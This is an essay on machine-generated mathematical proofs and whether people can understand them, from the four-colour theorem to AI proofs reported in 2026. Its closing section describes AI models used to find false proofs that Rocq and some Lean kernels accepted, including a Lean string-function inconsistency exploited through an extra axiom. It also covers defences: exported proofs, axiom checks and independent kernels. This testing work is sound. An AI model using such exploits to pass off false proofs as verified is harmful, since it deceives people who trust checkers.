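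The idea is to free up a colour. Suppose you have coloured a whole map except for one region, whose four neighbours are, in order, red, green, blue and yellow. Starting at the red neighbour, you mark every region you can reach by passing only through red and blue ones. If you never reach the blue neighbour, you can swap red and blue in all the marked regions, which turns the red neighbour blue and lets you colour the last region red. If you do reach it, the marked regions form a barrier between the green and yellow neighbours, so you can do the same swap with green and yellow, starting from the green neighbour, and colour the last region green.

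Every map has a region with at most five neighbours, so the four-colour theorem would follow if swapping colours worked for regions with five neighbours as it does for those with fewer. Kempe wrongly thought it did. Appel and Haken instead used a list of nearly 1,500 larger arrangements of regions, and dealt with each by swaps or similar changes. To prove that every map contains one of these arrangements, they gave each region with *k* neighbours a charge of 6 − *k*, which makes the total charge positive in any suitably drawn map. They then moved charge between nearby regions according to 487 rules, without changing the total, and showed that wherever positive charge remained, an arrangement from the list was close by.

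The proof of the four color theorem took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, and the part that people checked by hand filled 400 pages of microfiche, according to The Aperiodical's *Just how big is a big proof* (2016). *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020) records that Haken's daughter, Dorothea Blostein, helped with the checking. Few outsiders could repeat the checks. A student's survey, *The Four Color Theorem*, described some parts of the proof as so complex that nobody had yet tried to verify them.

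Haken understood more than the printout contained. Richard Lipton, who criticized program verification in 1979, recalled in the blog post *The Four Color Theorem* (2009) that Haken could look at a small arrangement and almost always tell at once whether it would work, while the computer took a long time. Haken also said he could easily replace any arrangement that turned out to be faulty.

*The Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1997) gave a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, 32 rules for moving charge and about 35 pages of text. In 1976 people had checked about 10,000 cases by hand and a computer had checked a billion colourings, but in 1997 programs did both, according to slides from the Topos Institute (2023). Georges Gonthier finished a formal version in Rocq in 2005, which removed the remaining doubts about correctness. To cope with the detail, he also had to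 find new symmetries and simplifications, which improved his own understanding of the proof.

The number of arrangements has since grown. Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) used 2,822, all of a type that needs only colour swaps. Inoue and colleagues use more than 8,200, and remark that "no human needs to look at our configurations". Their larger set gives a stronger result. Earlier proofs guaranteed one place where a map could be simplified, while theirs guarantees such places almost everywhere, in numbers proportional to the map's size. A program can therefore simplify many places at once and colour large maps much faster than before. They wrote the argument for people to read and left only the checking of cases to the computer.

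So readers now have a better outline of the proof than they had in 1976, but still no explanation that avoids checking the cases. Thomas, who helped write the 1997 proof, later called the theorem "not yet fully understood".

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler wrote that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. Twelve referees worked on it for years until they "became exhausted and quit", as Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. The journal Science reported that they told the editor they were only "99 percent" certain and couldn't vouch for the computer calculations. The full proof appeared nearly eight years after Hales submitted it.

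The proof divides space into cells around the balls, which turns a question about infinitely many balls into one about a single ball and its near neighbours. The positions of these neighbours form a graph. One program lists every graph that a counterexample could have, and others rule them out one at a time, using nearly a thousand inequalities that a computer also has to prove.

Hales started a project to write a formal proof, partly to bypass the referees. The project took about 20 work-years, ended in 2014 and produced half a million lines of code. A laptop can check the main part in five hours, but checking the inequalities takes about 5,000 processor hours. The collaborators used two proof assistants and translated one result between them by hand. Hales calls this translation the "weakest link" in the project.

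Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) explain in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they formalized a rewritten version of the 1998 proof, correcting hundreds of small errors as they went, and so can't certify that the original was free of mistakes. The rewriting made the text longer at first. It reached nearly 600 pages, and Hales feared it would reach 1,000. Then in 2007 Christian Marchal found another way to divide up space, which shortened the text to about 300 pages but gave the computer more cases and longer calculations. Hales and Ferguson had used the computer as a last resort in 1998, whereas the new version uses it freely to spare readers many laborious lemmas.

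The rewritten proof also contains an idea that people can grasp and use elsewhere. It concerns balls of radius 1 placed without overlaps around a central ball of the same size. Each surrounding ball has a weight, which is 1 if it touches the central ball and falls steadily to 0 as the distance between their centres grows from 2 to 2.52. The weights never add up to more than 12. It follows immediately that at most twelve balls can touch another of the same size, and mathematicians have used the inequality to solve two other open problems about packings. The inequality can be stated in a few lines, but its proof still depends on the computer.

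### The Robbins conjecture and Wolfram's axiom

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether all of it follows from three rules. Two of them say that the order and grouping of "or" don't matter. Writing + for "or" and *n* for "not", the third is:

*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*

Robbins couldn't find a proof, and Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on the problem. In the early 1980s Steve Winker showed, by hand but with hints from computer searches, that it would be enough to find two elements *C* and *D* with *n*(*C* + *D*) = *n*(*C*). On 10 October 1996, a program called EQP proved that such elements always exist, after searching for about eight days. William McCune's *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (1996) describes how a second program then wrote the proof out in detail, so that a checker simple enough for people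 to inspect could confirm it.

Explanations followed quickly. McCune published simpler proofs in 1997. In *The Robbins problem* (2001), Louis Kauffman filled in the argument using a new notation, which he argued opened to people an area that only computers had been able to reach. In *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras* (2001), Grabowski used one of several simplified versions to check the theorem in the proof assistant Mizar.

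A similar result from 2000 has had a very different history. Stephen Wolfram used an automated prover to show that Boolean algebra follows from a single rule about one operation, written here as a dot:

((*a*·*b*)·*c*)·(*a*·((*a*·*c*)·*a*)) = *c*

The proof has 307 steps and fits on two pages in tiny type. Wolfram wrote 25 years later, in *Who Can Understand the Proof*, that nobody, including him, had made much progress in understanding it. The program works by combining earlier statements into new ones, some of them 60 symbols long. Wolfram looked for the statements that many others depend on. One is the familiar *a*·*b* = *b*·*a*, which itself takes 104 steps to prove. The rest don't seem to appear anywhere in the mathematical literature.

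Both proofs are short, and both came from the same kind of program working in the same branch of algebra. In the Robbins case, though, the program only had to reach a condition that Winker had already identified and understood. Wolfram's proof has almost no intermediate results like that. The Robbins problem had also been famous for decades, so more people had a reason to study its solution. We can't tell from two cases which difference mattered more.

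### The Pythagorean triples problem

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proves that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

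A computer can check a colouring of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. To show that no colouring works for the first 7,825, Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million smaller ones and gave them to SAT solvers, the kind of program that performed poorly on the mutilated chessboard. The solvers ran on 800 processor cores for about two days. The proof was almost 200 terabytes, so they published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate it. Regenerating and checking the proof takes about 29,000 processor hours.

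Heule and colleagues described the proofs that SAT solvers write as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. They did find out why the colouring breaks down at 7,825 in particular. If you fix the colour of one number, 2,304 others have the same colour in every valid colouring of the first 7,824. Among these, 5,180 and 5,865 are always one colour, while 625 and 7,800 are always the other. But

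5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825² and 625² + 7,800² = 7,825²,

so 7,825 can't be either colour. Anyone can follow this last step, but only the computation shows why those four numbers have no choice of colour.

Heule and colleagues asked whether the theorem has a readable proof, or whether a gigantic list of cases is the best there is. Nobody seems to have found a readable proof in the ten years since, or shown that none exists.

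### Twenty-two million small theorems

In September 2024 Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project to determine which simple algebraic laws imply which others. The laws concern an operation ◇ that combines two things into one. Under the law *x*◇*y* = *z*◇*w*, every combination gives the same result, so *x*◇*y* = *y*◇*x* must hold too. But *x*◇*y* = *y*◇*x* doesn't imply that grouping is irrelevant. If ◇ takes the average of two numbers, order doesn't matter, but 0◇(0◇4) is 1 and (0◇0)◇4 is 2.

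There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, and so 22,028,942 possible implications between them. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants had settled every one by 14 April 2025, with proofs in Lean. About 37 percent of the implications are true. Only 10,657 of the true ones needed their own proof, because the others follow by chaining implications or by symmetry. *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026) notes that automated provers found a short proof in every true case. The false ones could be much harder to settle, and the hardest to refute took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

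No one will ever read all of this, but people can look up any pair of laws and study the proof, and in some cases they did. For example, every known proof that one particular law forces all elements to be equal was computer-generated until the participants rewrote one so that people could follow it. The project also drew attention to laws that hardly anyone had studied. *The Latent Space of Equational Theories* (2026) gives the example of two laws nicknamed Asterix and Obelix. Asterix implies Obelix whenever the operation acts on a finite set, but not always when the set is infinite.

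Bolan and colleagues suspect that they understood somewhat less because they used automated provers early on. Once a program had settled an implication, nobody had much reason to look for a more interesting proof that people could read. For another law, by contrast, they worked out a sophisticated theory that simple finite counterexamples later made unnecessary. They say they wouldn't have found the theory if they had found the counterexamples first.

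Bolan and colleagues also trained a small neural network on 1 percent of the answers, and it predicted the rest with 99.3 percent accuracy. They doubt that it could have done this just by chaining implications. If they are right, the laws have regularities that a network can use but nobody has yet put into words.

### Chess tables and a human comparison

A chess endgame table gives the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. Programmers build it backwards, starting from every possible checkmate and working out which positions lead there. The largest complete tables cover all positions with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion of them. A program can verify any entry by comparing it with the entries one move later, but the table doesn't explain why a position is won, lost or drawn.

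In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson built a table of perfect play for the chess ending of queen against rook, which textbooks treated as a routine win for the queen. The grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat the table's defence within fifty moves, from a position that perfect play wins in 31. He failed, because the defence repeatedly used moves that no textbook recommended. After studying the ending he tried again, and won the rook on the fiftieth move. So a strong player could learn something from the table, though not enough to play as well as it did. Larger tables are harder to learn from. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of a 243-move win with six pieces that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than a beginner does.

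People have also written proofs that nobody can survey, with little help from computers. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite systems of symmetries, as primes are of whole numbers. By the classification theorem, each one belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The proof is spread over about 10,000 pages by many authors, and no single person has checked it all. In the early 1980s Daniel Gorenstein announced that it was finished, but one part had a gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. Since the 1990s a small team has been publishing a shorter, unified version that still fills many volumes.

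Mathematicians used the classification theorem in the meantime, trusting the experts as they had with Fermat's Last Theorem. The classification was therefore less well verified than the Pythagorean triples proof. But each of its parts had an author who understood it and could answer questions about it, and no one could do that for any part of the 200-terabyte triples proof.

### What separated the cases

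Length is a poor guide to whether people can understand a computer proof. Wolfram's 307 steps remain unexplained after a quarter of a century, while readers can follow the plan of the far longer Kepler proof because people devised that plan and gave the computer specific jobs within it. Programs did nearly all the work on the triples and Wolfram's axiom, so readers had no such plan to follow. The Robbins proof falls in between, because people had already proved that the conjecture would follow from the result the program reached.

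Someone also needs a reason to go back to a proof. Inoue and colleagues wanted a faster way to colour maps, and Hales wanted to satisfy doubters. No other result is known to depend on the number 7,825, so curiosity would be the only reason to look for a readable proof.

The text of the four-colour and Kepler proofs became shorter over time, partly because the computer took over work that people had done. As computing gets cheaper, authors have more reason to hand work to the computer. This gives readers a clearer plan of the proof, but it also leaves a larger part of the argument unread.

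The Robbins proof shows that a proof found by a machine needn't stay opaque, and the four-colour theorem shows that fifty years of attention may not produce an explanation without case analysis. But a handful of famous examples can't show how often people come to understand machine proofs. Fame attracts people who write explanations, so obscure machine proofs probably get fewer of them. But these problems became famous partly because people had failed to solve them, so their proofs may be unusually hard to explain. People have also had different amounts of time to explain these proofs, from fifty years for the four-colour theorem to ten for the Pythagorean triples problem. And they had to write the explanations themselves, because the programs that found the proofs couldn't help.

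## The AI proofs of 2026 and the work of making them readable

Unlike the programs behind those older proofs, an AI model that finds a proof can also shorten it, describe it in English and answer questions about it. Five results from 2026 show how quickly readable accounts followed and who wrote them. Readable accounts of three of them, two counterexamples and an algorithm, appeared within weeks at most. The other two were proofs of more than ten million lines each. People already understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but not the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

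### Two counterexamples and an algorithm

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in the plane that can be exactly 1 apart. With four points, the corners of a square give four such pairs, and two equilateral triangles that share a side give five, if all the sides are 1. For large numbers of points, Paul Erdős used a fine square grid. If neighbouring grid points are 1/5 apart, each point away from the edge is exactly 1 from twelve others. Four of these lie along the grid lines and eight lie at a slant, because 3² + 4² = 5². Other spacings give more pairs, but the total grows only slightly faster than *n*. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could have more than *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, for some fixed number *C*.

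An internal OpenAI model disproved this. According to Understanding AI, the company announced the result exactly six months before the Riemann proof, so on 20 May. The mathematicians Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin published a digest, a shorter account for human readers, on the same day. They had almost certainly seen the proof in advance, so the digest probably took more than a day to write. The conjecture as stated above also has a much shorter, one-page disproof by Levent Alpöge, the mathematician behind the Riemann proof. Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* presents a Lean version of it. These disproofs show that Erdős's limit is too low, but not what the correct limit is.

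According to the Jacobian conjecture, if a polynomial map multiplies every area or volume by the same non-zero amount, another polynomial map can undo it. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) slides points sideways without changing any areas, and subtracting *y*² from the first coordinate undoes it. One polynomial map that multiplies every area or volume by the same non-zero amount but sends two different inputs to the same output is enough to refute the conjecture, because nothing can undo such a map.

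In July, people using Anthropic's Fable model found a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. That month, Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it was extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. A reader who does the calculation therefore learns that the counterexample works, but not how anyone could have thought of it. The counterexample doesn't settle the two-dimensional case.

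On 26 October, OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time, along with a Lean proof. Ten days earlier, an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm of Anthropic's own refutation without human input. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Algorithms are well suited to simplification because a reader can work through a small example by hand, see which step saves time and try leaving out the others. Nobody yet knows how fast the best possible algorithm for 3-SAT would be.

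### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents spent eleven days writing a formal proof of the theorem in Lean. People guided them only with occasional remarks about priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". Anthropic released the formal proof in September with a written walk-through.

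The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument that three mathematicians had published long before. Kevin Buzzard, who has led a community project to formalize the theorem since 2024, wrote that the code "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing", according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Buzzard had already said he was 99.9 percent sure that Wiles's proof was correct. A number theorist who wants to know why the theorem is true can read the published papers instead of the 13 million lines of code.

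Understanding the code itself is harder. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas, and says the code isn't yet in a form Mathlib would accept. Buzzard's grant commits him to building a document that lets people explore the modern proof, which takes a different route from Claude's. He doubts that Anthropic will write such a document.

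In their first attempts, the agents too lost track of what the project had already done, and they stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a map of how the theorems depend on one another and a description of each in ordinary language. The agents used these descriptions to find and reuse each other's results. So making a large machine proof easier to navigate can be useful even if no person will read it.

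The agents could also finish part of the proof without knowing which argument it used. On the sixth day, a human reviewer commented on a part they had completed a few hours earlier, based on the work of the mathematician Barry Mazur. Claude then reread the finished statements and worked out that they followed Mazur's 1977 argument, not his 1978 one.

### Who found the Riemann proof

Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis from 6 October to 16 November. In the four-page note that accompanied the code, Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's 1969 method, which proved a similar statement in a setting where polynomials replace whole numbers.

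Stepanov's method gives an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation. If a polynomial of degree 100 equals zero at every solution, there are at most 100 solutions, because the polynomial has at most 100 zeros. But a polynomial can also be zero several times over at one point, as (*x* − 3)^10 is ten times over at *x* = 3. If it is zero ten times over at every solution, each solution uses up ten of the hundred zeros, so there are at most ten solutions. Mathematicians call this repetition multiplicity and can detect it with calculus, because the polynomial's first nine derivatives are also zero at those points. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so Alpöge needed a substitute.

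He writes that two of his ideas worked together in a simplified problem, so he steered the search towards a similar situation in the real one. From there, he writes, Claude "began to leave me in awe". The substitute uses theta lifts, which turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Claude suggested applying about √*X* of them in a chain to study a sum over the primes up to *X*, which means about a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

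Alpöge acknowledges that he doesn't fully understand the proof. He says he has "little mastery" of automorphic forms on higher rank groups, a family of highly symmetric functions that the argument relies on. He is also less familiar with the arguments that Claude developed from his vague intuitions than he would otherwise be. When he wrote about the parts where Claude was the expert, he was partly paraphrasing a machine-written summary. He relied on Claude for the timeline of the discovery in his note too, which Claude reconstructed afterwards by searching for the key steps.

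Alpöge released only the code because he thought it inappropriate to attach a huge, unreadable text to such a famous problem. A footnote in the note says that he had "amused" himself by producing a text of more than 250,000 pages. Journalists took this number seriously. Alpöge explained in November that it was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, but MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) still repeated it in December. He had thought readers would recognize the joke from the absurdly pedantic wording of the first theorem, which began by observing that a number other than 1/2 must be greater or less than 1/2.

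### What people could read by December

It took only hours for a readable outline to appear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas that links each part of the argument to the Lean code, sums up the proof in three steps:

1. For certain sums over the primes up to *x*, the proof shows that the total is never much more than √*x*. This holds throughout long stretches of the number line, and there are such stretches arbitrarily far out.
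2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than 1/2, these sums would have to break that limit. So there is no such zero.
3. The zeros (other than the negative even numbers) come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line where the real part is 1/2. If there are none on the right, there are none on the left, so they must all be on the line.

A reader with some university mathematics can follow this plan, but nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. The atlas describes the other two steps as well understood.

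Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, wrote the guide *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, AI tools from three companies. He posted a 164-page version the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the day after that. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two smaller results. It proves the smaller results from theorems in the literature. It doesn't prove the main inequality, but reduces it to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms and works out the simplest case in full. The guide doesn't completely prove any of the thirteen, and it takes some of what it needs from the Lean code.

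Rubinstein's work did bring out an idea that people can grasp. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech report, explains that the proof constructs objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large, and uses the conflict between these two facts. To take a simple example, a positive whole number divisible by 2^20 must be at least 1,048,576. If you can also show that it is less than a million, you have a contradiction, so no such number exists.

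Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, who cut the Lean proof to 76,000 lines, also published a version of about 300,000 lines written to be easier to read, according to Techno-Science. Both versions prove the same results as the original.

By 1 December there were also two accounts in ordinary mathematical language, one of 1,687 pages published by a project called rh-lean-roadmap and one of 1,155 pages prepared by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. Root.cz reports that AI did much of the writing and that nobody had yet done a complete independent review.

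On 2 December, Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, posted a much shorter account, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026). The six-page paper builds on the Lean proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. It gives a short derivation of the Riemann hypothesis from an arithmetic bound, but Holtz notes in the abstract that it doesn't derive the bound itself, which still depends on the much longer argument. MeteoWeb nevertheless presented the paper as the heart of the discovery in a form that people could finally understand.

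Rubinstein and Holtz therefore both leave out a full proof of the arithmetic estimate, where most of the difficulty lies. The two longer accounts are meant to cover everything, but readers can't be sure they are correct. Twelve days after the announcement, people had a good outline, a central idea and several partial explanations, but no complete account that a person had checked.

AI help made it possible to produce these accounts so quickly, but it also makes some of them harder to trust. When Claude shortens a Lean proof, a kernel can confirm that the new version still proves the same theorem, but nothing comparable can check an explanation in English. For example, *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) is an interactive introduction for the public, written by Fable 5.2, that includes a chapter on the proof. If a text like this misdescribes a step, a reader who needs the explanation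 is unlikely to notice.

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, announced a 900-page draft of another proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had written it for mathematicians to read, but Understanding AI reported that they were still working through it. Computers had already checked the proof Alpöge announced, though nobody could fully explain it.

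| Result | Released in 2026 | First public form | Readable account | Written by | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | 20 May | A disproof by an OpenAI model | Same day | Alon, Bloom, Gowers, Litt and Sawin | The correct limit |
| Jacobian conjecture | July | A counterexample that is quick to check | Same month | Tao | The two-dimensional case |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | September | 13 million lines of Lean | Already existed; walk-through released with the code | Wiles and others; Anthropic | A guide to the modern proof |
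| Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October | An algorithm with a Lean proof | Within days | Other researchers | The fastest method for 3-SAT |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | 17 million lines of Lean | Outline within hours; nothing complete and checked by 2 December | Rubinstein, Holtz and others, often with AI | A readable, checked proof of the main estimate |

### Do machine proofs always shrink?

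Sernau's team cut the Riemann code by 99.6 percent in five days. Much of the reduction may have come from removing waste, since Alpöge had admitted that his code was "full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up before releasing it. The next machine proof could be much harder to shorten.

The Fermat proof seems to contain less obvious waste. About 2.5 million of its 13 million lines are generated boilerplate, and the agents' failed early attempts make up roughly 7 percent of the rest. Removing both would still leave nearly ten million lines, so the known waste doesn't explain most of the length. A complete rewrite might shorten it much more, as it did for the Riemann proof.

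Shorter code isn't necessarily easier to read, either. Sernau's readable version is about four times as long as the compact one. At the Stacks Project's rate of about 2,100 lines per printed page, 76,000 lines would be only 36 pages of mathematics, yet the attempts to write out the whole Riemann proof run to more than a thousand pages. Either the compact code packs far more into each line, or the written accounts spell out much more, or both.

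Explanations can also grow as they improve. Rubinstein's guide gained 101 pages in a day, partly because he added a worked example. The Jacobian counterexample was short from the start, so any digest of it would be longer. Nor can every long proof be shortened, because theorems on proof length show that some statements have only enormous proofs.

The proofs people hear about are also a biased sample, because shortening a famous proof makes the news and someone who fails to shorten an obscure one probably won't announce it.

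### Whether readers can keep up

Mathematicians disagreed about how much the lack of an explanation mattered. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", as Hindustan Times reported. He also wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." Calegari tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he defended Alpöge's decision to publish. Borrowing Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book, he said Alpöge had found the volume with the proof and taken it off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the usual sense.

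Alpöge also expects understanding to follow. In his note, he predicts that short arguments will come "fairly quickly", and he has promised to write the proof up properly. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said mathematicians had "really wanted to know why it was true". He thought the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understood it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

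Others thought that Alpöge should have understood the proof before releasing it. Brian Conrad of Stanford called the release "frankly completely outrageous". Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the code "garbled" and wanted an intelligible account before any announcement. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, whom Alpöge thanks in his note, said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all".

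Tao's remarks support both sides. He pointed out that the Riemann proof at least has a human author whom people can consult, though Alpöge can answer only some of their questions. He also said that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from it. In The New Indian Express, he compared solving problems this way to strip-mining, which takes all the fruits and leaves the landscape barren. This was an early judgement, and accounts from Rubinstein and others have since given mathematicians something to learn from.

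Alexander Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, gives a reason to expect the problem to get worse. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, he argues that companies train AI on mathematics because they can easily check answers with a proof checker instead of a human judge. The checker doesn't test whether people can follow a proof, so a clear proof and an incomprehensible one get the same reward if both pass. Gamburd therefore expects AI systems to produce proofs too strange and tangled for anyone to understand in a lifetime.

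Gamburd's main example is OpenAI's September proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. About ten thousand agents produced it in 88 hours. It has 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, and when Gamburd wrote, nobody had publicly reported reading it all. He compares it with Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster's earlier AI-assisted proof of a related result, whose main ideas Buckmaster explained to Tao in a half-hour phone call. Gamburd grants that people could presumably still read the OpenAI proof, but he predicts that there will be later proofs they couldn't read even if they tried.

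Gamburd is right that a reward for passing the checker gives a model no reason to write clearly, but it gives no reason to write obscurely either. People can ask for a clearer version afterwards, as Sernau's team did. The Fermat agents also worked better once they had descriptions in ordinary language. Companies can choose to supply an explanation with the proof. According to Anthropic, when a research version of Claude showed in August that at least 67.2 percent of the zeta function's zeros satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, up from 41.6 percent, two of the company's mathematicians studied the argument and wrote a concise note for experts.

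All of this takes people's time, and there are already signs that readers are falling behind. Mathlib has about 3,000 open proposals for changes, more than 600 of them active in the review queue. Buzzard, one of its maintainers, says reviewers are reluctant to look at AI-generated code because most of it is poor, and that the library doesn't currently accept reviews by AI. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* describes academics "scrambling" to work out how AI had solved hundreds of problems since September.

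The five results in the table are therefore a poor sample. A handful of leading mathematicians could explain these famous results, but they can't write digests of hundreds of results a month. Two of the five were also counterexamples, which are often easier to understand than a long proof. Gowers observed in August that most of AI's successes so far had been of this kind. He proposed a harder test of whether AI can prove theorems with methods that are new and surprising but seem beautiful and natural in hindsight.

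The ideas in these proofs may matter more than the number of proofs. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says researchers found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the full Riemann hypothesis. At first glance, he thought the Riemann proof was completely different. Even so, number theorists can start from two things they already knew, Stepanov's method and theta lifts.

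They might have no such starting point if an AI system had developed its mathematics alone. The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed a test in which a system gets no outside data or theory and must decide whether a deep conjecture by Srinivasa Ramanujan is true. Mathematicians settled that conjecture using large bodies of theory, and Sarnak expects the system to fail without them. If it succeeded, people would know that important statements were true without understanding why. None of the five results comes close to meeting that test, because the models behind them had learned from human mathematics.

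People may also find new uses for a proof before anyone has fully explained it. On 29 November, Axiom Math, the startup whose agents formalized the Stacks Project, announced that it had extended the Riemann method to further zeta functions. An independent check found that the code compiled, but the code assumes three theorems from the literature, and someone still has to confirm that it states them correctly. Applying an idea to a new problem has usually been good evidence that a person understands it, but when AI does much of the work, a successful extension may not show that anyone understands the method.

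## Attempts to fool proof checkers

Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof before anyone could explain it, because several proof checkers had accepted it. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard it is to get a false proof past a checker. In 2026 people used AI models to try to do this, and some succeeded, first with Rocq and then with Lean.

### Four protections

Attackers usually look for a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof, because anything can be proved from it. For example, someone who has proved that 0 = 1 can multiply both sides by any number to prove that the number equals 0. A kernel that accepted a proof of `False` would therefore accept both a proof and a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis.

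Lean's small kernel protects people from mistakes elsewhere in Lean, but not from a file that tampers with the kernel. Lean is a general-purpose programming language, so a proof file can also contain programs that run while Lean reads it. *Verifying leangoppa* (cr.yp.to, 2023), a guide to checking one Lean proof, warns that malicious code can spoil the verification or destroy files.

Careful users therefore export the proof and check the export separately. The export lists every definition, statement and proof in the kernel's language and contains no executable code. A tool called comparator then checks that the exported theorem is the one they wanted proved.

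Checking the list of axioms can expose another kind of trick. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presents a tiny "proof" of the theorem that Lean marked as correct. Trail of Bits, the security company that published it, had been using GPT-5.6 to review code and found that one of Lean's functions for cutting up text gave different answers depending on how Lean ran it. The different answers make a contradiction, which can be used to prove anything. The kernel hadn't made a mistake, because the proof used an extra axiom that, in effect, allows compiled code to be trusted. Anyone who asked Lean for the proof's axioms would have seen four instead of the usual three.

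The last protection is to run the export through kernels that other people wrote. Chris Bailey wrote one, nanoda, in the language Rust, and Mario Carneiro wrote another, lean4lean, in Lean itself. In February, Breitner (2026) counted five checkers in the Kernel Arena, a public site that tests them. By late November the Arena had 36 entries, including some in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX.

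### Seven false proofs in Rocq

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin gave Claude Opus 4.6 some tips from experts and about 72 hours of computing time to look for proofs of falsehood. It found seven that Rocq accepted. It found none that Lean's official kernel accepted, but nanoda accepted two and lean4lean accepted one.

Stérin cautioned that the tips had been better for Rocq, so the result doesn't show that Lean's kernel is safer. It also doesn't show that any theorem people had already proved in Rocq is false. Claude wrote these proofs to exploit bugs, and a proof written without that aim might never trigger them.

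De Moura replied in the essay *Who Watches the Provers?*, arguing for several independent kernels because a false proof would then have to get past all of them. Stérin's results fit this argument, since the official kernel didn't accept the false proofs that nanoda and lean4lean accepted.

The official kernel's clean result was weaker evidence. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that nobody had reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. This could mean there were no bugs, or that nobody able to find them had looked hard enough. By the end of July 2026, people using AI had found at least two soundness bugs in the kernel of Lean 4.

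### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The first of these bugs was fairly harmless. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) released a fix on 22 July. An attacker could exploit it only by running a program alongside the kernel, which already allowed cruder ways to cheat. People who checked an export with comparator were safe.

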